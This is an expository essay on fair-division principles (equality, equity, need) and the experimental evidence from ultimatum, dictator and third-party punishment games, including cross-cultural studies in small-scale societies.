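# Equality, equity and need as principles of fair division across cultures

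## Three rules for dividing the same goods

Distributive justice concerns how people should share benefits and burdens when their claims may conflict. Philosophers have argued about it since Plato and Aristotle. Since the mid-twentieth century, psychologists, economists and anthropologists have also asked what people in different societies consider a fair share. Three rules recur in the answers. Under equality, everyone gets the same share. Under equity, in the narrow sense used in psychology, shares are proportional to contribution. Under need, people further below a required level of a good get more of it.

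Suppose Anna, Ben and Carla hold 120 sacks of grain between them. They produced different amounts, and their households need different amounts to get through the year.

| | Anna | Ben | Carla |
|---|---|---|---|
| Sacks produced | 60 | 40 | 20 |
| Sacks the household requires | 20 | 30 | 70 |
| Share under equality | 40 | 40 | 40 |
| Share under equity | 60 | 40 | 20 |
| Share under need | 20 | 30 | 70 |

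All three divisions use up the harvest, and each has an ordinary defence. Anna grew half the grain and can ask why she should hand most of it over. Carla can answer that her household will go hungry on 20 sacks while Anna's has three times what it can eat. Ben can say that they farm together and should split the harvest equally without keeping accounts. They can keep disagreeing even if they are all honest and right about the facts of the harvest. But Anna does best under equity and Carla under need, which makes it harder to infer what people believe is fair from what they demand.

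### The rules defined

Equality is the simplest rule to compute, since each share is the total divided by the number of claimants. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Equality* (2001) entry, following Aristotle, calls this numerical equality and contrasts it with proportional equality, in which people receive amounts in proportion to some relevant quality. Numerical equality is the special case in which everyone has that quality equally.

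The standard formula for equity comes from J. Stacy Adams, a psychologist at General Electric who studied how workers judge their pay. Adams, in *Inequity in Social Exchange*, compared a Person (*p*) with some Other (*a*) and held that equity exists when

Oₚ / Iₚ = Oₐ / Iₐ

Here O stands for outcomes, or what someone receives from an exchange, and I stands for inputs, or what they bring to it. Outcomes include pay and status, but also monotony or danger, which count as negative. Each total is a weighted sum of the items that Person considers relevant. If sacks received are the outcome and sacks produced the input, the 60/40/20 division gives all three farmers a ratio of 1. Equal shares give Anna 0.67, Ben 1 and Carla 2. Division by need widens the spread to 0.33, 0.75 and 3.5.

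Adams expected such a gap to cause discomfort on both sides, with the underpaid feeling resentment and the overpaid feeling guilt. He thought people probably tolerate more overpayment than underpayment before it troubles them, because they can attribute it to good luck. His formula describes when people feel that an exchange is inequitable, but it cannot justify the claim that goods ought to be divided according to the ratio.

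The need rule gives more to people with a larger gap between what they require and what they already have. If the whole harvest is still in the common store, the gaps are 20, 30 and 70 sacks. Carla's gap doesn't depend on Anna or Ben, whereas her equal share depends on how many others have a claim and her equitable share depends on what the others contributed. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Justice* entry distinguishes comparative from non-comparative principles in this way, and classes principles of sufficiency, on which justice requires that each person have enough, as non-comparative.

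### What each rule leaves open

Principles of distribution differ in what they distribute, to whom and on what basis, according to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Distributive Justice* entry. Naming one of the three rules specifies only some of these.

The 40/40/40 division applies equality to households. If Anna's household has two members, Ben's three and Carla's seven, equality among persons gives each person ten sacks, or 20/30/70 by household, which is the same as the division by need. People may also disagree about what to equalise, since giving each household the same number of sacks leaves Carla's children hungrier than Anna's. It can also be unclear who counts as a claimant. A fourth household up the valley, whose crop failed, may or may not be one. Some philosophers hold that comparative principles bind only people who already stand in a certain relationship, such as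 taking part in a joint enterprise or living under the same state. On that view, the answer depends on the fourth household's ties to the other three.

Equity also needs a comparison group. Adams assumed that people compare themselves with someone similar, usually a co-worker, but left it to others to develop a theory of how people choose that person, and there still isn't one. Fehr and Wu (2026), in *An agenda for real-world fairness research to inform policy and organizations*, list the choice of reference group among the field's unresolved problems and cite evidence that people find inequality among their own co-workers considerably more unfair than inequality in society at large.

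Different divisions can satisfy Adams's formula, depending on whether contributions are measured by output, effort, seniority or some combination. If all three farmers worked the same number of days and Anna simply has better soil, equity by effort gives each of them 40 sacks. If Anna has farmed for ten years, Ben for twenty and Carla for thirty, equity by seniority gives them 20, 40 and 60 sacks, which reverses the order by output. Giving equal weight to each person's share of the output and share of the years results in 40 sacks each again.

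Adams argued that an attribute counts as an input only if its possessor recognises it and thinks it relevant to the exchange. An employee who believes in seniority may therefore feel wronged when the employer promotes on merit (performance or effort) alone, as may an employer who believes in merit but is forced to promote by seniority. Adams also relayed an observation that, among bank clerks in Paris, those born in the city were dissatisfied with earning the same as provincial colleagues who did identical work. They thought a Parisian upbringing deserved recognition, but the bank's management did not.

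Which inputs count as relevant depends largely on culture. Adams (1963), in *Toward an Understanding of Inequity*, cited a study of Japanese factories in the 1950s where pay depended largely on age, education, length of service and family size, and hardly at all on productivity. The study is no guide to Japanese pay today. A wage that rises with the number of children looks like payment by need, but if family size may count as an input, the wage also counts as equity under Adams's formula, as does the 20/30/70 division of grain. The formula can fit almost any division if the list of inputs is long enough, so equity is a distinct rule only if inputs are limited to what people contribute.

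The need rule is difficult to apply because the required level has to be set. Seventy sacks might only keep Carla's household alive, or might also provide seed for spring and something for a wedding. A poor harvest adds a second problem. With 90 sacks, one could bring as many households as possible up to their level (20/30/40), leave each of them ten sacks short (10/20/60), or meet three quarters of every requirement (15/22.5/52.5). The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy asks whether a sufficiency principle under scarcity should maximise the number of people who have enough or minimise the total shortfall. In this case the total shortfall is 30 sacks under all three schemes, so minimising it gives no reason to prefer any of them. After a harvest of 150 sacks, every requirement is met, and the need rule gives no guidance on how to divide the remaining 30.

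### Efficiency, entitlement and procedure

Other considerations often produce the same division as one of the three rules, but for different reasons. Efficiency concerns the size of the total. If half of any grain carried between farms spoils on the way, the efficient choice is to leave the sacks where they are. If each farmer's crop is in that farmer's own barn, the result is 60/40/20, which matches equity by coincidence. If a flood had swept the whole harvest into Anna's barn, the efficient choice would be to leave all of it there. Experimenters can distinguish the two principles by making transfers wasteful. In *Attitudes to inequality*, Almås, Cappelen and colleagues (2022) describe a design in which taking two dollars from one worker gives another only one.

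Entitlement depends on how people came by what they hold. In the best-known version, Robert Nozick's, a holding is just if the owner acquired it legitimately or received it by free transfer from someone who had. Before anyone trades, this too may yield 60/40/20. If Anna then gives Ben 50 sacks because she likes him, the holdings become 10/90/20, which is just under entitlement but fits none of the three rules.

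A fair procedure can still produce unequal shares. If the three drew lots for the entire harvest, they would have equal chances, but two of them would get nothing. The philosopher John Rawls distinguished procedures that guarantee a result that is fair by an independent standard, such as having the person who cuts the cake take the last slice, from procedures like a coin toss, where the only standard of a fair result is the toss itself. In psychological studies reported by the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy, people often cared more about how an institution treated them than about how they fared. According to Fehr and Wu, people's idea of a fair process includes consistency, impartiality, transparency, respect and a chance to be heard. Carla might accept 20 sacks from a village meeting that had listened to her but refuse the same 20 from Anna.

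### Agreeing on fairness and disagreeing on shares

Aristotle noticed the pattern in Greek politics. In Book 5 of the *Nicomachean Ethics* he wrote that everyone agrees a just distribution must follow merit in some sense, though "they do not all specify the same sort of merit". Democrats meant free status, and supporters of oligarchy meant wealth. (By merit he meant any ground for deserving a share, not only performance.) The Roman law code of Justinian defines justice as the will to render to each his due, which Anna, Ben and Carla could all accept. They could also accept the principle that one should treat like cases alike, which the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy calls empty until someone specifies which features make two cases alike. Agreement on such principles rules out some divisions, such as dividing the grain by whim, but it doesn't determine which row of the table to choose.

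People can also disagree over shares without disagreeing over principles. The farmers might all accept equity but dispute whose field some of the sheaves came from, or all accept need but dispute how much seven people eat. They might see their relationship differently, as business partners or as kin. The psychologist Morton Deutsch, who sorted principles of justice into equality, equity and need, argued that the fitting rule changes with the kind of relationship. Or Anna might privately believe in need but argue for equity because it would give her 40 more sacks. In *Fair and Square*, Konow (2001) proposes that people share a few general principles of justice and that context matters because it affects how they interpret those principles. If he is right, disinterested people should disagree less as they come to see a case the same way, whereas people who hold different principles would disagree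 as much as before even if they agreed on the facts.

An AI system that allocates resources, such as hospital appointments, relief supplies or computing time, may be told to divide them fairly. That instruction is compatible with equality, equity and need, and with many variants of each. Do people share enough of an idea of fairness to determine what the system should do, or must someone first choose the rule, the measure and the comparison group?

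### Kinds of evidence

Economic games have people divide real money between themselves and someone else. Generosity costs the player money, so a generous choice is better evidence than a generous opinion. The motive is harder to identify, because a player who offers half may believe in equal shares, fear a refusal, or want to look decent. Almås and colleagues also point out that in many early games, nobody had earned the money. With no earnings to consider, every view of fairness leads to an even split, so a 50/50 division doesn't show whether the player believes in equality or equity.

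In spectator experiments, the participant divides money between two other people, who have often done some work for it, and gains nothing either way. In an early version with undergraduates in Los Angeles, spectators divided earnings roughly in proportion to what each worker had produced. By varying whether work or a lottery created the gap in earnings, researchers can sort spectators into egalitarians, meritocrats and libertarians, according to which inequalities they leave in place. The method cannot show how far spectators would stick to the same judgement if their own money were at stake. Fehr and Wu regard this as a central unsolved problem, since most designs either remove self-interest or fail to separate it from the participant's fairness principle.

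Vignettes are short written cases, like the one about the grain, which respondents judge for fairness. A researcher can change one detail, such as the size of Carla's household, and hold the rest fixed. Respondents give up nothing by answering, so vignettes measure only stated judgement. Attitude surveys have the same weakness. They reach far more people, but answers to their questions about real incomes depend on beliefs about what caused those incomes as well as on principles. Two people who both accept rewards for performance and reject rewards for luck will disagree about the same income gap if one thinks hard work caused it and the other thinks luck did. Ethnographers live in a community for months or years and record who gives what to whom, who asks, and who cannot refuse. They see sharing among people who know each other, where it has lasting consequences, but they cannot vary one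 factor at a time.

For a long time, most of the experimental evidence came from a narrow group of people. In 2010 Joseph Henrich, Steven Heine and Ara Norenzayan complained that behavioural scientists made broad claims about human psychology from samples drawn entirely from Western, educated, industrialised, rich and democratic (WEIRD) societies. Much of this was due to convenience, because researchers recruited students at their own universities. Data from such samples alone cannot show whether a pattern holds for people in general or only for undergraduates.

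The worry is partly justified for fairness. Almås and colleagues ran a spectator experiment in 60 countries, with participants recruited through the Gallup World Poll. Whether inequality came from performance or luck mattered more to spectators in the OECD, whose members are mostly rich countries, than to those elsewhere. National samples solve only part of the problem because they include few foragers or herders. Evidence on those societies comes mostly from ethnography and from games that researchers ran in the field.

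## What ultimatum and dictator games measure

Two games, both first played in university laboratories, supply much of the evidence on sharing. In the ultimatum game, the experimenter gives a proposer a sum of money, say $10, and the proposer offers some of it to a responder. If the responder accepts, they divide the money as proposed. If the responder rejects the offer, both get nothing. In the dictator game, one player, the dictator, decides how to divide the money, and the recipient cannot reject the division. In the standard versions of both games, the players are anonymous to each other and cannot haggle.

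We can work out what purely selfish players would do by starting from the last move. A responder who cares only about money prefers one dollar to none, so she accepts any positive offer. A selfish proposer who foresees this offers one dollar and keeps nine. If the responder threatened to refuse anything below four dollars, the proposer would have no reason to believe her, because refusing one dollar would leave her with nothing. A selfish dictator gives nothing, because the recipient can't refuse.

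Werner Güth and colleagues ran the first ultimatum experiment in 1982. *Cultural differences in ultimatum game experiments* (Oosterbeek, Sloof and van de Kuilen, 2003) reports that proposers offered 37 per cent of the money on average, and that one responder turned down 1.20 marks out of 4. The common interpretation is that responders would rather lose money than accept unfair treatment. Proposers may care somewhat about fairness, but they also expect responders to reject small offers.

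### When a generous offer is prudent

Suppose a proposer with a pot of 10 knows how often responders accept each offer.

| Offer | Responders who accept | Proposer keeps if accepted | Proposer's average earnings |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 20% | 9 | 1.80 |
| 2 | 40% | 8 | 3.20 |
| 3 | 70% | 7 | 4.90 |
| 4 | 90% | 6 | 5.40 |
| 5 | 100% | 5 | 5.00 |

A proposer dividing 10 earns the most on average by offering 4, so even one who cares nothing for the responder should give away 40 per cent of the money. Offering 5 costs only another 0.40 on average and removes the one-in-ten chance of being rejected and getting nothing, so a selfish but cautious proposer might offer half. Someone who saw only the offers could not tell either proposer from one who believes in sharing.

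The best offer also depends on the responders. If 80 per cent of them accepted an offer of 3, the proposer would earn 5.60 on average by making it, and 4 would no longer be the best choice. Two equally selfish proposers in different cities may make different offers because they expect different reactions. A gap in average offers between two societies therefore does not necessarily mean that their proposers disagree about fairness.

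### The Fehr–Schmidt model

Rejections need another explanation, since a responder who refuses money gives up income for certain. In 1999 the economists Ernst Fehr and Klaus Schmidt proposed that people care about their own money and also dislike inequality in either direction. This is inequity aversion, although the "inequity" in their model is any departure from equal payoffs, whatever the players contributed. For two players, *i* and *j*, who receive xᵢ and xⱼ, the utility of player *i* is

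Uᵢ = xᵢ − αᵢ · max(xⱼ − xᵢ, 0) − βᵢ · max(xᵢ − xⱼ, 0)

The parameter α measures how much *i* minds having less than *j*, and β how much *i* minds having more. Fehr and Schmidt assumed that β is no larger than α, much as Adams had guessed that people tolerate overpayment better than underpayment. They also assumed that β is at least 0, which rules out people who enjoy being ahead, and less than 1, which rules out people who would throw away a dollar to reduce their lead by a dollar.

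Now take a pot of size 1 and an offer *s* of no more than half. If the responder accepts, she has *s*, the proposer has 1 − *s*, and she is behind by 1 − 2*s*. Her utility is *s* − α(1 − 2*s*). If she rejects, both have nothing and her utility is 0. She accepts when

s − α(1 − 2s) ≥ 0, that is, when s ≥ α / (1 + 2α)

With α = 1, the lowest share she accepts is one third. From a pot of 10 she refuses 3, because 3 − (7 − 3) = −1, and accepts 4, because 4 − (6 − 4) = 2. With α = 0 she accepts any offer, and the threshold never rises above one half, however large α is. The formula can also be used to estimate a range for α from responders' choices. In the table above, the 10 per cent of responders who refuse an offer of 4 must have an α above 2, while the 20 per cent who accept an offer of 1 have an α of at most 0.125.

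When a dictator who is ahead gives away a dollar, she loses a dollar but shortens her lead by two, which is worth 2β to her. The model therefore predicts that dictators with β above one half split evenly and those with β below one half give nothing. In the ultimatum game, a proposer with a high β offers half in any case, while one with a low β offers the amount she expects to earn her the most. If that offer is close to half, the two types of proposer are hard to distinguish.

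Rejections don't prove that the model is right about motives. Suppose a responder has no interest in equality but counts each dollar the proposer gets as a loss of 50 cents to herself. She accepts when *s* is at least half of 1 − *s*, so she too refuses anything below one third. Intentions matter as well. Sally Blount found in 1995 that responders would accept lower offers from a random device than from another player who stood to gain. Utilities that depend only on the final amounts cannot explain that difference.

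### Results from industrial societies

The best-known early comparison of countries is *Bargaining and Market Behavior in Jerusalem, Ljubljana, Pittsburgh, and Tokyo* (Roth, Prasnikar and colleagues, 1991). Participants in each city played either an ultimatum game or a market game in which several buyers competed to make an offer to one seller. In the market game, competition soon drove prices in every city to the level predicted for selfish players, with nearly all the money going to the seller. In the ultimatum game, players departed from the selfish prediction in all four cities, by different amounts. Offers were highest in the United States and Yugoslavia, lower in Japan and lowest in Israel.

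Roth and colleagues used the market game as a check. If translation, currency or the experimenter's manner had caused the differences in bargaining, they would probably have affected the market too. The check is useful but imperfect, because under competition any attitude can have little effect on the price. A buyer who hates unequal outcomes can't prevent one by bidding low, since another buyer will outbid him.

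Responders did not reject offers more often where offers were lower. Responders in Jerusalem were apparently willing to accept divisions that those in Pittsburgh would have refused, and proposers in each city made offers that suited the local responders. This fits a difference in what people consider an acceptable offer better than a difference in generosity. Costa-Gomes and Zauner, in *Ultimatum bargaining behavior in Israel, Japan, Slovenia, and the United States*, reanalysed the data with a model in which each player puts a weight on the other's earnings. On average, responders put a negative weight on proposers' earnings in all four countries. The rejections may therefore partly reflect resentment of the proposer's gain as well as a belief in equal shares.

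A study with only one city per country cannot separate national culture from local differences, because Pittsburgh may differ as much from New York as from Jerusalem. Oosterbeek and colleagues note that a later study of students in Pennsylvania and Tokyo found higher offers in Japan, the reverse of the 1991 result, and that another found no difference between Vienna and Kyoto.

A meta-analysis of ultimatum games pooled 75 results from 37 papers and 25 countries. Proposers offered 40 per cent of the pot on average, and responders rejected 16 per cent of offers. Offers did not differ significantly between world regions, but rejections did. Asian responders rejected offers of a given size more often than Americans did, and responders in the eastern United States rejected them more often than those in the western states. Income per head, the Gini index and national scores for trust and individualism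 predicted neither offers nor rejections. Of the cultural traits tested, only respect for authority was clearly associated with offers, which were lower where it was stronger.

The null result for offers is weak evidence that proposers are alike everywhere. Each experiment counted as a single data point, 28 of the 75 results came from the United States, and the Asian group combined Japan with Mongolia and Papua New Guinea. The averages also hide how much offers varied within each place. Method affected the rejection rate, which was about 13 percentage points higher when responders had to state in advance the lowest offer they would accept than when they responded to a specific offer.

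Engel (2010) pooled more than a hundred experiments in *Dictator Games*, the standard summary of results from the dictator game. On average, dictators gave about 28 per cent. More than a third gave nothing and about one in six gave exactly half, but many others chose an amount in between, which the simple Fehr–Schmidt model does not predict. The average gift is about 12 percentage points below the average ultimatum offer. Fear of rejection is the obvious explanation, but the two averages come from different sets of experiments, so the gap is only a rough measure of how much that fear raises offers.

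Grech, Nax and Soos, in *Incentivization matters*, checked Engel's dataset against the original papers and found many errors. The most common was listing the standard deviation of the gifts as the standard error of their mean, which gave large samples too little weight. In their corrected regressions, students gave about 12 points less than other people. After controlling for differences in design, they detected no difference between dictators in Western countries, developing countries and indigenous communities.

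Marini and Ulivieri (2024), in *Meta-analyses in Economic Psychology*, combined results from several kinds of experiment, including dictator games, and found that a country's level of individualism predicts behaviour after controls for economic development and other cultural differences. Earlier ultimatum data had shown no such link. Cultural attitudes may have more influence when recipients cannot refuse an offer, but a correlation between countries cannot establish this, since it doesn't show that more individualistic people within a country behave differently.

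### What a dictator's gift can mean

Although dictators have no strategic reason to give, their average gift is an imperfect measure of a society's norm of sharing. One reason is that the money in most of these experiments is a windfall, so believers in equity and believers in equality will both split it evenly. Believers in need may still depart from an even split if they know that one player is poorer. Grech and colleagues found that dictators gave about 13 points more to recipients in need.

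People also give to look decent, or to avoid disappointing someone who is waiting for money. In the same regressions, dictators gave about 6 points more when the experimenter made their identity public, and about 8 points less when they could hide from the recipient what share they had passed on. Double-blind procedures, under which even the experimenter cannot link a choice to a person, made no significant difference. Jason Dana and colleagues tested the motive more directly by letting dictators with ten dollars leave with nine, without the recipient ever learning of the game. Staying was the better choice both for a selfish player, who could keep all ten dollars, and for a player who wanted to give the recipient one. A sizeable minority still took the nine dollars and left. A belief about the right division does not easily explain why they would give up a dollar to avoid being asked.

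How much dictators give also depends on the choices the game allows. In a 2007 experiment, the economist John List let some dictators take money from the other player as well as give it. Far fewer of them gave anything than in the usual game, although they could still give the same amounts. In the usual game, giving nothing is the most selfish choice, so some dictators may give a little to avoid making it. When they can also take money, they can give nothing and still look restrained.

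The pooled data are less clear on this point. Engel found no significant effect of an option to take. FORRT's *Dictator games*, an entry in an atlas of replications, records that Zhang and Ortmann (2014) recoded the variable and found a large, significant effect. In the corrected data of Grech and colleagues, the option lowers giving by about 6 points, but the estimate isn't statistically significant. List's result deserves more weight because he varied the option within one experiment, whereas a meta-analysis compares experiments that differ in many other ways.

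People in ultimatum games still share when the sums are large. The median pot in the data was 10 dollars, but the largest was worth 17.6 per cent of a year's average income per head. Going from the smallest pot to the largest, relative to local income, lowered the share offered by less than 6 percentage points. Responders rejected less often as pots grew, but the share they were offered mattered much more to them. A pot about 50 per cent larger reduced rejections only as much as one extra percentage point in the offer. In dictator games, giving was about 8 percentage points lower when experimenters paid out every decision than when they paid out none.

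### Separating principles from strategy

One remedy is to have the players earn the money. In Grech and colleagues' data, dictators gave about 17 points less when they had earned the pot themselves and about 13 points more when the recipient had earned it. The increase is better evidence for equity because giving more to a stranger who did the work costs the dictator money, while a dictator who keeps more of her own earnings may be following the principle or using it as an excuse.

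Spectator designs go further and remove the chooser's stake altogether, which excludes both prudence and greed, though not the wish to look good.

In a third-party punishment game, a third player watches a dictator divide the money and may then spend some of her own to reduce the dictator's earnings. She was not the victim and gets nothing back, so Fehr and Wu treat such punishment as a sign that people are enforcing a standard. But if she has 5 dollars and the dictator kept 9, she may pay only because she dislikes having less. Experimenters can remove this motive by giving her more than the dictator has.

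A method that Erin Krupka and Roberto Weber published in 2013 measures the norm itself. Participants rate how socially appropriate each possible division is, and earn a bonus if their rating matches the most common one. Even a participant who privately thinks dictators may keep everything does best to report what she expects others to say, so the ratings reflect a shared standard rather than private opinions. Krupka and Weber found that people rated the same final division differently depending on whether the dictator reached it by giving or by taking, which helps to explain List's result.

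People do not follow a standard merely because they share it. The philosopher Cristina Bicchieri defines a social norm as a rule that people prefer to follow provided they expect most others to follow it and believe that most others think they should. Experimenters can measure each expectation separately and change one while holding the other fixed. Bicchieri and Erte Xiao told dictators either what earlier dictators had done or what they had said one ought to do. When the two messages conflicted, what others had done had more influence. A low average gift may therefore come from people who approve of sharing but think that hardly anyone does it. Fehr and Wu similarly distinguish norms, which are properties of groups, from social preferences, which belong to individuals. Researchers still know little about how often people adopt a norm as a preference of their own and follow it when nobody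 is watching.

### One choice and two unknowns

Even with earned money and no fear of rejection, how someone with a stake divides money depends on both what she thinks is fair and how much weight she gives fairness against her own income. Suppose Anna and Ben each invest 10 dollars in separate projects. By luck, Anna's money quadruples and Ben's only doubles, and Anna divides the total of 60 dollars. An egalitarian would call 30 each fair, and so would a meritocrat, since they invested the same amount. A libertarian would let Anna keep the 40 that her project produced. If Anna takes 45, she may be a libertarian who took 5 dollars more than she thinks fair, or an egalitarian who took 15 more.

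Seeing how a person divides money in several pairs helps identify which ideal they hold. In another pair, Anna invests 20 dollars and her money doubles, while Ben invests 10 and his quadruples, so the pot is 80 dollars. Egalitarians and libertarians both favour 40 each, while a meritocrat would give Anna two thirds, or about 53. Almås and colleagues describe a 2007 experiment of this kind, in which Cappelen and colleagues matched each student with several partners whose investments and luck differed. By comparing what each student kept across pairs, they estimated how many students held each ideal and found substantial numbers for all three.

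That estimate assumes that a person applies the same ideal every time. Anna might instead be a libertarian in the first pair and a meritocrat in the second, because those principles pay her best. She would keep 40 and then 53, and could defend each choice on principle. A statistical model based on one fixed ideal per person would count some of this behavior as plain self-interest.

Few designs can separate a person's fairness ideal from the weight they give it, which Fehr and Wu attribute partly to the assumption of fixed types. They propose having the same people make decisions in several settings, first as spectators and then with their own money at stake, and estimating the ideal and its weight together. If Anna gives two strangers 30 dollars each as a spectator but takes 45 when she is one of the pair, the extra 15 looks like self-interest, but she may instead have sincerely come to think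 that luck should count once her own luck was involved.

The same ambiguity affects comparisons between societies. If dictators in one country keep 60 per cent of the money and those in another keep 75, the second group may have a different view of what is fair, or may hold the same view but be less willing to give up money to act on it.

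## Bargaining and giving in small-scale societies

Until the mid-1990s, nearly everyone who had played the ultimatum game in studies was a university student. In 1996 the anthropologist Joseph Henrich took it to the Machiguenga, who grow food in small gardens cleared by burning in the Amazon forest of south-eastern Peru. In *Does Culture Matter in Economic Behavior?*, Henrich (2000) reported that they bargained quite differently from students. Proposers offered 26 per cent of the money on average, and most often 15 per cent. More than three quarters of the offers were below 30 per cent, yet responders rejected only one.

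Henrich ran the same procedure with graduate students in Los Angeles who knew him and would meet him again, and they offered 48 per cent. So knowing the experimenter doesn't easily explain the low Machiguenga offers. But only 21 Machiguenga pairs had played, and the result might have been peculiar to them.

Twelve field researchers then ran the game in fifteen small-scale societies, meaning communities of foragers, herders or small farmers where most dealings are face to face. Henrich, Boyd and colleagues published a first report in 2001 and the full account, *'Economic Man' in Cross-cultural Perspective*, in 2005. In all, 564 pairs played for at least a day's wage, without knowing who their partner was.

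| Society | Pairs | Mean offer | Most common offer | Offers rejected |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Lamalera (Indonesia) | 19 | 57% | 50% | no data on real offers |
| Aché (Paraguay) | 51 | 48% | 40% | 0 of 51 |
| Orma (Kenya) | 56 | 44% | 50% | 2 of 56 |
| Au (Papua New Guinea) | 30 | 43% | 30% | 8 of 30 |
| Gnau (Papua New Guinea) | 25 | 38% | 40% | 10 of 25 |
| Tsimane (Bolivia) | 70 | 37% | 50% and 30% | 0 of 70 |
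| Hadza (Tanzania) | 55 | 33% | 20% and 50% | 13 of 55 |
| Machiguenga (Peru) | 21 | 26% | 15% | 1 of 21 |
| Quichua (Ecuador) | 15 | 25% | 25% | 0 of 14 |

Mean offers ranged from 25 to 57 per cent of the money, whereas those in industrial societies usually lie between 40 and 50. Responders' behaviour varied just as much. Nearly half of the Tsimane offers were at or below 30 per cent, and responders accepted all of them. The Aché also accepted every offer, but few of them received a low one, so this doesn't show what they would have refused.

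No society had both proposers and responders who behaved as the selfish model predicts. Fear of rejection explains some of the generosity, but in about half of the groups where the researchers could estimate which offer would have earned proposers the most, the mean offer was clearly higher. Fear of rejection plays no part in dictator games, which were played in three of the societies. The Orma gave 31 per cent, the Tsimane 32 and the Hadza 20, and all or nearly all players gave something.

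### Explanations from local institutions

Henrich and colleagues attribute many of these results to how people in each place already deal with one another. Machiguenga and Tsimane families are largely self-sufficient, cooperate little with outsiders and seem to care little about local opinion. The Machiguenga did not use personal names until recently, presumably because they rarely had to refer to anyone outside their kin. On this reading, a small offer from an unknown person breaks no rule, so a responder has no reason to give up money by rejecting it.

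In Lamalera, people hunt whales in large crews. When a crew brings in a catch, a designated person cuts it into set parts for the harpooner, the crew, the sail maker and others in the village. Michael Alvard ran the ultimatum game there with a stake worth ten days' wages, using packs of cigarettes instead of cash so that it wouldn't look like gambling. Of the proposers, 63 per cent offered exactly half, and most of the others offered more. Dividing the stake may have felt to them like dividing a whale. Alvard showed responders low offers that he had made up, so the Lamalera data cannot show how they would have answered the real ones.

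Many Au and Gnau proposers also offered more than half, but responders refused these offers about as often as low ones. In their villages, as in much of Melanesia, people compete for status by giving. Someone who accepts a gift, even an unsolicited one, owes a return, and the giver may later demand it at an awkward time or as political support. Unpaid debts make the receiver subordinate, so people often decline very large gifts. A player who brings this habit to the game may turn down 60 per cent of the money even though the anonymous giver could never collect the debt. The Fehr–Schmidt model allows for such a refusal only if the responder dislikes being ahead so strongly that she would rather have nothing, and the model's limit on β, which measures that dislike, rules this out.

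These explanations are plausible, but the researchers produced them after seeing the results. If Lamalera's proposers had made low offers, the researchers could have explained those too, by noting that whalers divide a catch by fixed rights and owe a stranger nothing. In Paraguay, some of the resemblance to daily life also came from the instructions. To help the Aché understand the game, Kim Hill compared it to how they share the fat of hunted animals, and they then divided the money much as they divide meat. John Patton called both the Achuar and the Quichua of Ecuador to the game as if to a *minga*, a cooperative work party. The Achuar offered 43 per cent and the Quichua 25, so presenting the game as cooperative was not enough to produce generous offers.

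For a more systematic test, the team ranked the societies on several features. The field researchers stood in a line and changed places with their neighbours until everyone agreed on the order. Two of the rankings together accounted for 47 per cent of the variation in mean offers. One was the payoff to cooperation, or how far people's livelihood depends on working with others outside the immediate family. The other combined market integration (how far people live by buying and selling) with settlement size and political complexity. A difference of one standard deviation in either ranking went with about half a standard deviation's difference in mean offers. However, the rankings were subjective, and the researchers made them after running the games.

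### The second project

The team addressed several of these weaknesses in a second round. *Markets, Religion, Community Size, and the Evolution of Fairness and Punishment* (Henrich, Ensminger and colleagues, 2010) reports on 2,148 people in fifteen populations, ten of them new to the research. The participants included foragers, herders and farmers, as well as employees in Accra and residents of a small town in Missouri. Researchers now used the same script everywhere, drew adults at random, set the stake at one day's local wage and tested each player's understanding beforehand.

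Players took part in a dictator game, an ultimatum game or a third-party punishment game, and most of those who played the dictator game also played the ultimatum game. Responders and third parties had to say in advance what they would do about each possible offer. With a stake of 100 in the punishment game, the third party received 50 of her own and could pay 10 to take 30 from the dictator. If the dictator had kept 90, punishing him left him with 60 and her with 40. This cut her disadvantage from 40 to 20, so dislike of having less could again explain the punishment.

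The researchers measured market integration as the average percentage of calories that households in a community bought. It was 0% for the Hadza, 1% for the Au, 7% for the Tsimane and 100% for Accra and Missouri. They recorded world religion as yes for Christians and Muslims and no for everyone else. Community size was the number of people in the village or camp and ranged from 20 to 4,600. The table gives the estimated differences in offers, in percentage points of the stake, after controlling for age, sex, education, income, wealth, household size and community size.

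| | Dictator | Ultimatum | Third-party punishment |
|---|---|---|---|
| 20 points more market integration | +3.4 | +2.0 | +2.2 |
| Adherence to a world religion | +6.4 | +10.4 | +0.5 |
| Both, from no bought food to all food bought | +23 | +20 | +11 |

The association with markets held in all three games, even after controlling for continent. Across populations, market integration accounted for 52 per cent of the variation in mean dictator gifts. It explains much less of the difference between individuals, since the full models account for only 10 to 14 per cent of the variation in what people offered.

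The evidence for an association with religion is weaker. The association was uncertain in the dictator game, close to zero in the punishment game, and disappeared once the researchers controlled for continent. About nine in ten participants were Christian or Muslim, and the rest came mostly from four populations, so the data can hardly separate religion from whatever else distinguishes those populations.

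The researchers added the Sursurunga, a second population from Papua New Guinea, because the Au had been such an exception in the first project. The Au again made high offers while buying almost no food, and the Sursurunga behaved in the same way. Without the Au, market integration would account for 71 per cent of the variation in dictator gifts instead of 52. People can evidently learn to give generously from competitive gift-giving as well as from a market.

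The Tsimane data pose a smaller problem, because researchers had to send some players home overnight after instructing them and ran another session straight after a church service. In the paper's online supplement, Henrich, Ensminger and colleagues report that the association between markets and ultimatum offers is no longer statistically significant when the Tsimane are excluded (p = 0.13). They argue that both irregularities would, if anything, have raised offers, whereas Tsimane offers were low.

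Punishment depended on community size. The researchers worked out the lowest offer each person would leave unpunished. With the other variables held at their averages, the most common answer in a community of 50 people was zero, meaning that they would punish no offer, however low. In a community of 5,000 it was half. Henrich, Ensminger and colleagues suggest that gossip and reputation discourage bad behaviour where everyone knows everyone, and that larger communities need members who will pay to punish offenders.

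Frank Marlowe, who ran the Hadza games, and his colleagues found that people in smaller societies give less in the dictator game but are no less willing to punish on their own behalf by rejecting a low ultimatum offer. In the 2010 regressions, by contrast, people in small communities punished less in the ultimatum game too. The first project's Hadza results fit Marlowe's view better. The Hadza live in tiny camps, but they rejected 24 per cent of all offers and 43 per cent of those at or below a fifth of the money, and they rejected positive offers more often than students in Pittsburgh did. One society cannot settle the question. There is stronger evidence that people in small communities leave unfairness to others unpunished than that they tolerate unfairness to themselves.

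### Whether markets are the cause

The researchers did not control how much these communities traded, so causation could run in either direction. Trading may teach people to treat strangers fairly, or people who already do so may find it easier to trade. Henrich and colleagues say they cannot tell which came first. Markets also tend to arrive with other changes. In the first project, the ranking for market integration correlated at 0.91 with political complexity and at 0.93 with how often people deal with strangers. The second project measured trade better, but its sites were not a random sample of societies. The supplement describes their selection as partly opportunistic, because the team needed experienced researchers who already had a field site and were free to go.

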